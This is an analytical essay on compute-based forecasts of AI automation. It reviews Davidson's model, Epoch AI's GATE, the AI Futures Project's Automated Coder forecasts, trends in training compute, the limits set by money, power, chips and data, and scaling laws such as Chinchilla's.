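Davidson measures AI's ability by the share of tasks it could perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts once organisations would find it profitable to hand it to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a reason to define progress by automated labour: a collection of narrow programs could transform the world before any single system qualified as AGI.

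The model uses two numbers to link compute to automation. The first is the compute required to automate every task. Drawing on Cotra's work, Davidson put this at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 methods. The second is the effective-compute gap between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. He estimated this gap at four orders of magnitude, with another two between 1% and 20%. His evidence included how AI's abilities change with model size in different fields and how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

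Two kinds of feedback speed up the crossing. First, AI that can do some research tasks adds to the effort to improve chips and methods. In the model, doubling the research effort on software produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so if effort grows 2.4-fold in a year, efficiency triples. Second, once AI can do about 6% of all tasks and 20% of AI research tasks, investors recognize its value and spending on chips and research grows faster.

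With Davidson's settings, the model reached full automation around 2040. An early 2025 update moved this to about 2030 by changing two inputs. The first was the growth of effective compute, which Davidson had assumed to be about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's data showed training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and methods improving threefold a year, which together make about 12-fold.

The update's second change was to the amount of compute required for full automation. It assumed that the AI systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks. From that starting point, Davidson's curve put full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP, only about 5.3 orders of magnitude higher.

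| Inputs | Requirement (FLOP) | Yearly growth at the start | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 10³⁶ | 2.5-fold | About 2040 |
| New growth rate only | 10³⁶ | 12-fold | Late 2034 |
| New requirement only | 2 × 10³² | 2.5-fold | 2032 |
| Both | 2 × 10³² | 12-fold | Late 2028 |

The update's figure of 2030 is an average over scenarios in which growth slows to different degrees. Its central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028. A pessimistic scenario reaches it in 2035, based on 1% automation in 2024, a gap of eight orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, and much slower growth.

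The new growth rate was a measurement that Davidson's model lacked. The 2.5% was a guess, supported by tests in which AI systems matched human researchers on tasks of up to a few hours, and it made a larger difference than the growth rate. It also reversed the effect of a wider gap. When the requirement is fixed, a wider gap brings full automation earlier because AI starts to help with research sooner, but when today's level of automation is fixed instead, a wider gap raises the requirement and delays full automation.

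Critics of this approach doubt that a single percentage can describe what AI can do. Progress might come in jumps, or some tasks might depend on abilities that more compute does not bring. Davidson replied that he knew of no better way to represent gradual improvement, and that a sceptic could treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale running from today's AI to AI that can do everything. This is a fair defence of the 2023 model, which took its endpoint from Cotra, but it works less well for the update, which depends on knowing where 2024's systems stood on the scale.

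The model also assumes that developers can train and deploy improved systems without delay. This probably makes the last stage too fast, since a new method is of little use until someone has trained a system with it.

### Investment that follows expected returns

Davidson chose in advance how fast spending would grow before and after investors recognized AI's potential. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, instead calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The planner aims to give a typical household the best consumption over time and can foresee how much work AI will do.

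Investment in AI buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. Some of that compute trains better models, which can do more tasks. The rest runs the models as "digital workers", whose output pays for further investment. Costs rise steeply if the planner expands chip production too quickly, because new factories take about two years to build.

GATE links compute to automation by a simple rule. Up to a threshold, more compute automates nothing new. Beyond it, every order of magnitude automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do them all. With the default settings, the rule between the two ends is:

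Share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) / 5.9

The share of tasks that AI can do starts to rise when C, the effective compute with 2025 methods, reaches 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. It passes one half at about 10³³·² and reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵. Letting a model reason for longer can substitute for some of its training. In GATE, 100 times more inference compute has the same effect as 10 times more training compute. The most that can be substituted is two and a half orders of magnitude of training compute, which takes five orders of magnitude more inference compute. A model trained with 10³⁴ FLOP could therefore do every task, but the hardest ones would need 100,000 times more inference compute.

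Epoch AI lists the compute requirement, the width of the gap, and the returns to research on chips and software among GATE's most important settings. It measured many of the other settings, such as the price of chips and the time it takes to build a factory, or took them from published studies. The requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ is a rough figure taken from Cotra's report, so the model still relies on a comparison with the brain. The figure is also about a hundred times Cotra's median. It should have been lower, because GATE counts effective compute from 2025 and Cotra counted from 2020, which leaves five years of better methods between them.

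Current AI also makes the threshold look too high. Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which falls short of 10³⁰·⁶ even with the full allowance for inference and a generous one for better methods. Yet AI now does far more programming than it did at the start of 2025. If this work counts as part of the initial 10%, that share has little connection with what AI was doing when the simulation began.

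Despite this high requirement, GATE's default settings produce full automation in 2034, because the model's planner invests on a scale that no one has attempted. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners committed $500 billion to the Stargate project. The planner invests so much because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so having machines do the same work even a few years sooner would be worth a great deal.

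The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* also highlighted the model's forecast that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho agree that this is "far too aggressive to be plausible". They tried to get more plausible results by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that workers who lose their tasks cannot switch to other tasks. The first two assumptions reduced initial investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

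Potlogea and Ho also point out that some critics find GATE too cautious. It leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, and it does not allow AI to improve its own software rapidly without a huge expansion of the economy. But these omissions do not necessarily offset errors in the other direction. Potlogea and Ho could not explain why real investors spend so much less than the planner, and until someone can, GATE's date is not a forecast. The model does show that the return on full automation could justify far more spending than extrapolating from past budgets would suggest, provided investors expect automation to work.

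### Requirements from current AI systems

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025 and has revised it since. The model forecasts the Automated Coder and then tracks AI's progress as it automates the rest of AI research. Like Davidson's, it has a feedback loop: as effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding, so developers can run more experiments. AI also gets better at choosing which experiments to run. Both lead to better methods, which raise effective compute further.

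Several things slow the loop down. New ideas become harder to find as methods improve, ten programmers working at once are not ten times as fast as one, and experiments need chips as well as code. An earlier model from the same group left out the need for chips and neglected the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The new model's median date for full coding automation was three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the modelling, including fixes to both of these problems. The group has said that the modelling changes mattered more than any new evidence about AI.

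The December version set the compute requirement using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. The December version converted the growth of time horizons over time into growth per unit of effective compute, then extrapolated until the horizon was long enough for an Automated Coder. Past horizons are measured, but the horizon an Automated Coder needs is a matter of judgement, and so is whether each doubling will come more easily than the last. In Daniel Kokotajlo's version, assuming that doublings do not get easier delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years.

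Critics objected that no one knows what a horizon of several years means, and that the values under discussion, from 3 to 125 years, were far longer than automating coding should require. One of the model's authors agreed that 125 years was too long. The authors also replied that the model used the horizon only to set the effective compute required, so another measure could replace it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two such measures in August 2026, one of which is revenue. A simple forecast from the previous December extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, or most of world output, by around the end of 2031. Revenue is easy to measure, but it isn't clear how much of it would mean that AI had reached a given ability. Every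 earlier industry that grew this fast also eventually slowed down.

The measure they prefer is how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so what grows is the excess over 1. If the excess doubles at a steady rate, the wait for an Automated Coder is:

Months = doubling time × log₂ [(target − 1) / (speed-up today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The speed-up's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, these estimates put the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

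The table changes one of these estimates at a time.

| Change | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2 | 33 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 |
| Target is 32 | 25 |

The target is a judgement, but it affects the forecast least. This is the method's main advantage over forecasting from time horizons, where the target is a large source of disagreement. The doubling time affects the forecast most, because the time needed to reach the target is proportional to it.

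Neither the doubling time nor today's speed-up is well measured. The evaluation organisation METR found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which it considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average answer was 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this doubling time to about three and a half months because the newest model was well above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of deference to other researchers who think progress is slower.

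One objection to the surveys is that people who use AI tend to overestimate how much time it saves them, as METR has found. Lifland and colleagues answer that this affects the doubling time only if the bias is growing. If staff always report three times the true excess, for example, the excess still doubles at the true rate. That is correct, but the estimate of today's speed-up would still be too high, and the bias may well have grown as better models made users more enthusiastic. The surveys also cover fewer than four doublings of the excess, and the forecast needs more than four further ones.

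All three measures lead to similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the measures were independent, but they all extrapolate the same recent period of fast progress, the same people chose their targets, and the rest of the model is identical.

The simple version of the speed-up method assumes that whatever has driven the recent doublings will continue at the same pace, and it includes no figure for compute. The full model uses the speed-up to set how much effective compute is required, so it predicts a later date if companies run short of chips or money.

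## How fast has training compute grown, and how long can it continue?

Every forecast based on compute needs a growth rate, and the date it predicts is very sensitive to that rate. Since 2018, researchers' estimates of the rate for the largest models have fallen from tenfold a year to four- or fivefold. Sustaining even the lower rate takes rapidly rising amounts of money, chips and electricity. By 2026 the industry's spending was approaching 1% of world output.

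### Measuring the trend

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", applies both to AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The first is to count the arithmetic operations. AlexNet's developers passed 1.2 million images through the network 90 times. Each pass of an image took 0.75 billion multiplications and as many additions, and calculating the adjustments to the network's weights tripled the work, for a total of just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second is to count chip time. Two chips, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second, ran for about five and a half days. OpenAI assumed that they used a third of their capacity, which also gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

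The two methods often agree well, but OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of three is about eight months' growth. Errors of that size hardly affect a ten-year trend, but they can reverse the order of two recent models ranked by training compute.

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, whereas from 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually but thought it a mistake to be confident that it would end soon.

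Carey (2018) replied within weeks that such growth would quickly become unaffordable, and rough arithmetic supports him. OpenAI put the price of the chips used for the largest runs in the single-digit millions of dollars. If the price was $5 million, and a dollar bought 1.35 times as much computing power each year as the year before, tenfold annual growth would require 7.4 times as much spending each year. The chips for one run would then cost about $1 trillion by 2024, equal to OpenAI's figure for the world's yearly hardware budget.

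The trend was already ending. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept growing tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 10³¹ FLOP, which is 20,000 times as much as Grok 4 used.

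Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems and attributed the earlier result to a mixture of two groups. From late 2015, a few large companies began to train models with about 100 times more compute than everyone else, so a single line fitted to both groups rises too steeply. Training compute doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary models and every 9.9 months for the large ones. The 9.9-month figure is based on only 16 models, which the researchers selected partly by intuition.

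Epoch AI later tripled the data and replaced that intuitive choice with a rule that counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it came out.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | About tenfold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Ordinary | 2010–2022 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
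| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large | 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Leading language models | Since 2020 | Fivefold | 5.2 months |

The growth rate for the ten largest models excludes two versions of AlphaGo, a game-playing program. Including them lowers the rate by almost a whole unit, to 3.3-fold a year, so the estimate is still sensitive to which models are counted. Epoch AI also checked its figures by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of four- to fivefold a year predicts 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵. Grok 4, released after Epoch AI published the check, also fits the projection. The increase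 from GPT-3 to Grok 4, over just more than five years, works out to about 4.3-fold a year.

### Spending, better chips and longer runs

A run's compute is the product of three things: the money spent on its chips, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the time for which the chips run. Their growth rates therefore multiply. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has improved 1.35-fold a year and that the training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Together these give 1.9-fold growth. To reach fivefold, spending on the chips must have grown about 2.6-fold a year:

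2.6 × 1.35 × 1.4 ≈ 5

The 2.6 was calculated by dividing the overall trend by the other two factors, so it includes their errors and any change in how fully developers use their chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated directly that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. This cost includes the chips in proportion to how much of their working life each run uses, so it already reflects longer runs. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.35 therefore gives growth of 3.2-fold a year, and even the top of the range gives only 4.2. Multiplying by the factor for longer runs as well would give 4.5, which matches the trend, but it would count longer runs twice. The different starting years and chips' growing use of less precise, faster arithmetic may each explain part of the shortfall.

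Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth of training compute. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run achieves less than a shorter one that finishes on the same day. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, the effective compute of a run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date is proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is largest when L = 1/r. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or between eight and nine months. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will drop from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year unless developers buy chips faster.

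### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A company that can afford a record-breaking training run may have better uses for its chips. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in the relative value of two stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data, and post-training, which shapes how it uses what it has learned. Developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. From September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason at length, which made extra post-training so productive that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer who would have spent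 $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, but could now spend $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more high-quality training problems, and the company faced pressure from competitors. Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

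Although the final run was smaller, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments. The trend measures the size of the final run, so it has become a poorer guide to how much computation goes into making a model.

The saving was also temporary. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch AI mentions, the two are equal after eight months, and further growth means more total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and You expected the first pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027.

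Outsiders can't yet check the prediction about GPT-6. In May 2026 Epoch AI still had little data on closed models released since early 2025, and the largest training run it knew of was Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the largest run had followed the trend of fivefold growth a year, it would now be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either companies have made much larger runs without disclosing them, or growth in the largest run has fallen behind the trend.

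### How much computing power there is

It is easier to estimate how many chips a company has than how it uses them. Researchers count chips in H100 equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. Running all 1.7 million for three months at 40% of capacity would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about what the fivefold trend implies for a training run in late 2026. Such a run would have needed all the chips OpenAI had at the start of 2026, but only about a quarter of those it had at the end of the year if its fleet has kept quadrupling.

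Newer figures suggest that the leading companies have kept up most of this pace. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Better chips should make computing power grow faster than spending, but rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, which offsets some of the gain.

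The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's chips. The data showed signs of further slowing since 2024, but these were not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation of chips.

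Leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only if they take a larger share of it. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If world capacity instead grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to late 2026, they reach 80% in just over three years, in early 2029. Once they hold 80%, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's.

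### The 2024 forecast for 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examined whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each likely bottleneck would allow.

| Limit | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
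| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking these limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which is also the size that fourfold annual growth would reach. If methods improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, such a run would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, close to Cotra's median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴. Developers would therefore get close to her median this decade if the trend lasts until 2030, but otherwise not until well after.

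The compute used in the largest training run would have to grow threefold a year from Grok 4's release to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. If no run has surpassed Grok 4's by the end of 2026, it would have to grow 4.5-fold a year from then on.

### Money

Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for such a run, whose chips and buildings would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies have since shown that they will invest on that scale. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on data centres and equipment that year and still fall short of demand. Epoch AI expected industry-wide investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

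The cloud companies can no longer pay for further growth out of income alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed in June 2026 that, by the third quarter, five of them were on course to invest more than their operations bring in. So far lenders have supplied the rest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt behind a single Anthropic expansion, announced when the company's revenue was under $9 billion a year. Of this debt, $34.5 billion pays for chips that Anthropic will lease. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that amount, the main part of which pays 5.75% interest. Investors in the remaining $4.5 billion, who have no such promise and are repaid last, get 8.5%.

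Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two. But the case also shows how much lenders relied on older companies to bear the risk, and those companies cannot keep guaranteeing debts that triple every year.

The longer-term limit follows from arithmetic. Suppose that spending on AI infrastructure is 1% of world output in 2026, that a dollar buys 1.35 times more computing power each year, and that the economy grows by 3% a year. If the computing power bought each year grows by a factor G, then after t years

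Share of world output = 1% × [G / (1.35 × 1.03)]^t

| Yearly growth in computing power bought | Yearly growth in spending | Share of output, 2028 | Share of output, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 2.3-fold | 70% | 3% | 7% |
| 2.5-fold | 85% | 3% | 10% |
| Fourfold | 196% | 8% | 68% |
| Fivefold | 270% | 13% | 167% |

Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. Paying for fourfold annual growth in computing power would take more than two thirds of world output by 2030, and fivefold growth would take more than all of it. Even the 2.5-fold annual growth of recent years would take a tenth, which investors would supply only if AI were already earning enormous sums. Epoch AI likewise said in a May 2026 analysis that fourfold growth beyond the next few years is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

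A forecast that extends today's growth rate through the 2030s thus assumes part of its own conclusion. The assumption could still be true, since AI that did much of the world's work could pay for its own expansion, as in the GATE model. But a forecast of what happens if AI falls somewhat short of that should use a lower growth rate after about 2029. Even with spending fixed at 1% of output, the computing power bought each year would still grow 1.4-fold annually, and developers would keep most of what they had already bought.

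### Electricity

Epoch AI thought in 2024 that power would probably be the first physical limit. Its estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times longer. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centres had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

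Connecting power plants to the grid is harder than building them. Developers could build gas or solar plants in under two years, and Epoch AI put the cost of the power supply in 2030 at about 40% of the cost of the chips. But in the United States, new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants had recently been waiting five years to join the grid.

Even so, the leading companies plan to have power sooner than the 2024 projection implied. That projection put US AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts by 2030, with roughly a third going to the best-supplied company. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI expected its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, and that some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

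If OpenAI meets its target, a 6-gigawatt training run would use roughly half of the company's capacity in 2027. Slow grid connections could still delay the data centres. Building one next to an existing power plant, as Amazon has done beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, reduces the need for grid connections, but large plants have probably already committed much of their output.

### Chips and memory

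The 2024 forecast looks too cautious about chips. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100 equivalents. It assumed one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million by 2030. Manufacturers had already sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027.

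The tightest constraints on production are packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, planned to expand packaging by 60% a year. In Epoch AI's model, new chip generations improved performance by 44% a year. Together these rates imply 2.3-fold annual growth in computing power, close to the 2.5-fold growth in sales since then. Sales have thus grown about as fast as production could expand. Rising rental prices also suggest that buyers want more than manufacturers can make. More money would not quickly increase output, because new chip factories take years to build.

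### Data

To train a larger model efficiently, developers increase its size and its data in roughly equal proportion, and compute grows with the product of the two. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web held around 500 trillion. Using all of it would allow about 30 times more data, a model 30 times larger and 900 times more compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected compute growing fourfold a year to reach this point in about five years. Images and video might double or triple the supply of data, but it is uncertain how much a model can learn about reasoning from them.

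With such sources included, Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. The Direct Approach's central case requires two quintillion, a hundred times even the upper figure, so a developer could not meet it by pretraining on human data alone.

Models can also produce their own training data, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI estimated that this might double the compute needed for a run, since generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it. Later reasoning models learned largely from problems with checkable answers, so the idea works in those fields. It is less clear how far it extends beyond them. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities that pretraining has already created. It also predicts that training text will run out at about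 the time compute growth becomes three to four times slower. In that case, progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release could take another 20 to 25 years.

### Delay inside a training run

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Developers split the data into batches, and the chips must finish one batch and share the results before they start the next. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, enlarging them further adds little to what the model learns per step.

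Epoch AI worked out a deliberately pessimistic case in which data centres across the United States train one model together. The two round trips that signals make after each batch take about 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model trains on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays between chips inside each data centre set a tighter limit, but they still allow at least 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 15 times the compute of the run forecast for 2030, so money, power and chips are likely to limit training well before delays do.

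### What a slowdown would do to AI's abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months.

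Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of methods A. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm. Methods improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

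growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. Methods can improve at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which requires λ × growth of E = β × growth of A. Methods therefore improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute R, both grow at the same rate as R, and the first equation becomes

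growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

Since the horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant over that period. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every seven months, which matches the observed rate. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

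One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they reach it seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because models can do only shorter tasks that reliably, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. For example, if the growth rate halves after three years, a milestone that was four years away is delayed by one year, and one that was eight years away by five.

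To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within each set of results, and 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training. But they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. When they let γ decline to match this, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven, so the length of the delay is much less certain than whether there would be one.

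Whitfill and colleagues also assume that only experimental compute limits the improvement of methods. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without needing more chips. When they added a human research staff growing 1.6-fold a year to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not include AI systems that do research, whose numbers could grow much faster than a company's staff. They accept that their forecast holds only while compute is the bottleneck, or until a software-only singularity begins.

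## Does more training compute reliably produce more capable models?

If developers keep their methods and data the same, they can predict quite accurately how much a model's loss will fall when they add compute. They are much worse at predicting what the model will then be able to do. Since 2024, they have also made models far more capable with almost no change in loss, mainly by training them to reason at length.

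### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, text or compute. The relationship was a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute, used efficiently, cut the loss by about 11%.

Such a law is useful because small training runs are cheap. Developers fit a curve to the results of small models and rely on it when they commit computing resources to a large one, as the online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

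Kaplan and his colleagues also advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and little for more text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found instead that model size and training data should grow about equally. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but was four times larger and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

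They summarised their results in the formula that Epoch AI's Direct Approach later used:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, estimated at 1.69. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. A (406) and B (411) set how large these penalties are, while α (0.34) and β (0.28) set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher.

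The two penalties make up the reducible part of the loss. The cost of halving it follows from the exponents.

1. Halving the size penalty takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times more parameters.
2. Halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times more tokens.
3. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it must grow 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91 times.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that takes three years. Chinchilla's total loss would fall only from 1.94 to 1.81.

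These exponents were slightly wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published constants fitted it badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times more compute, or a little over two and a half years of growth.

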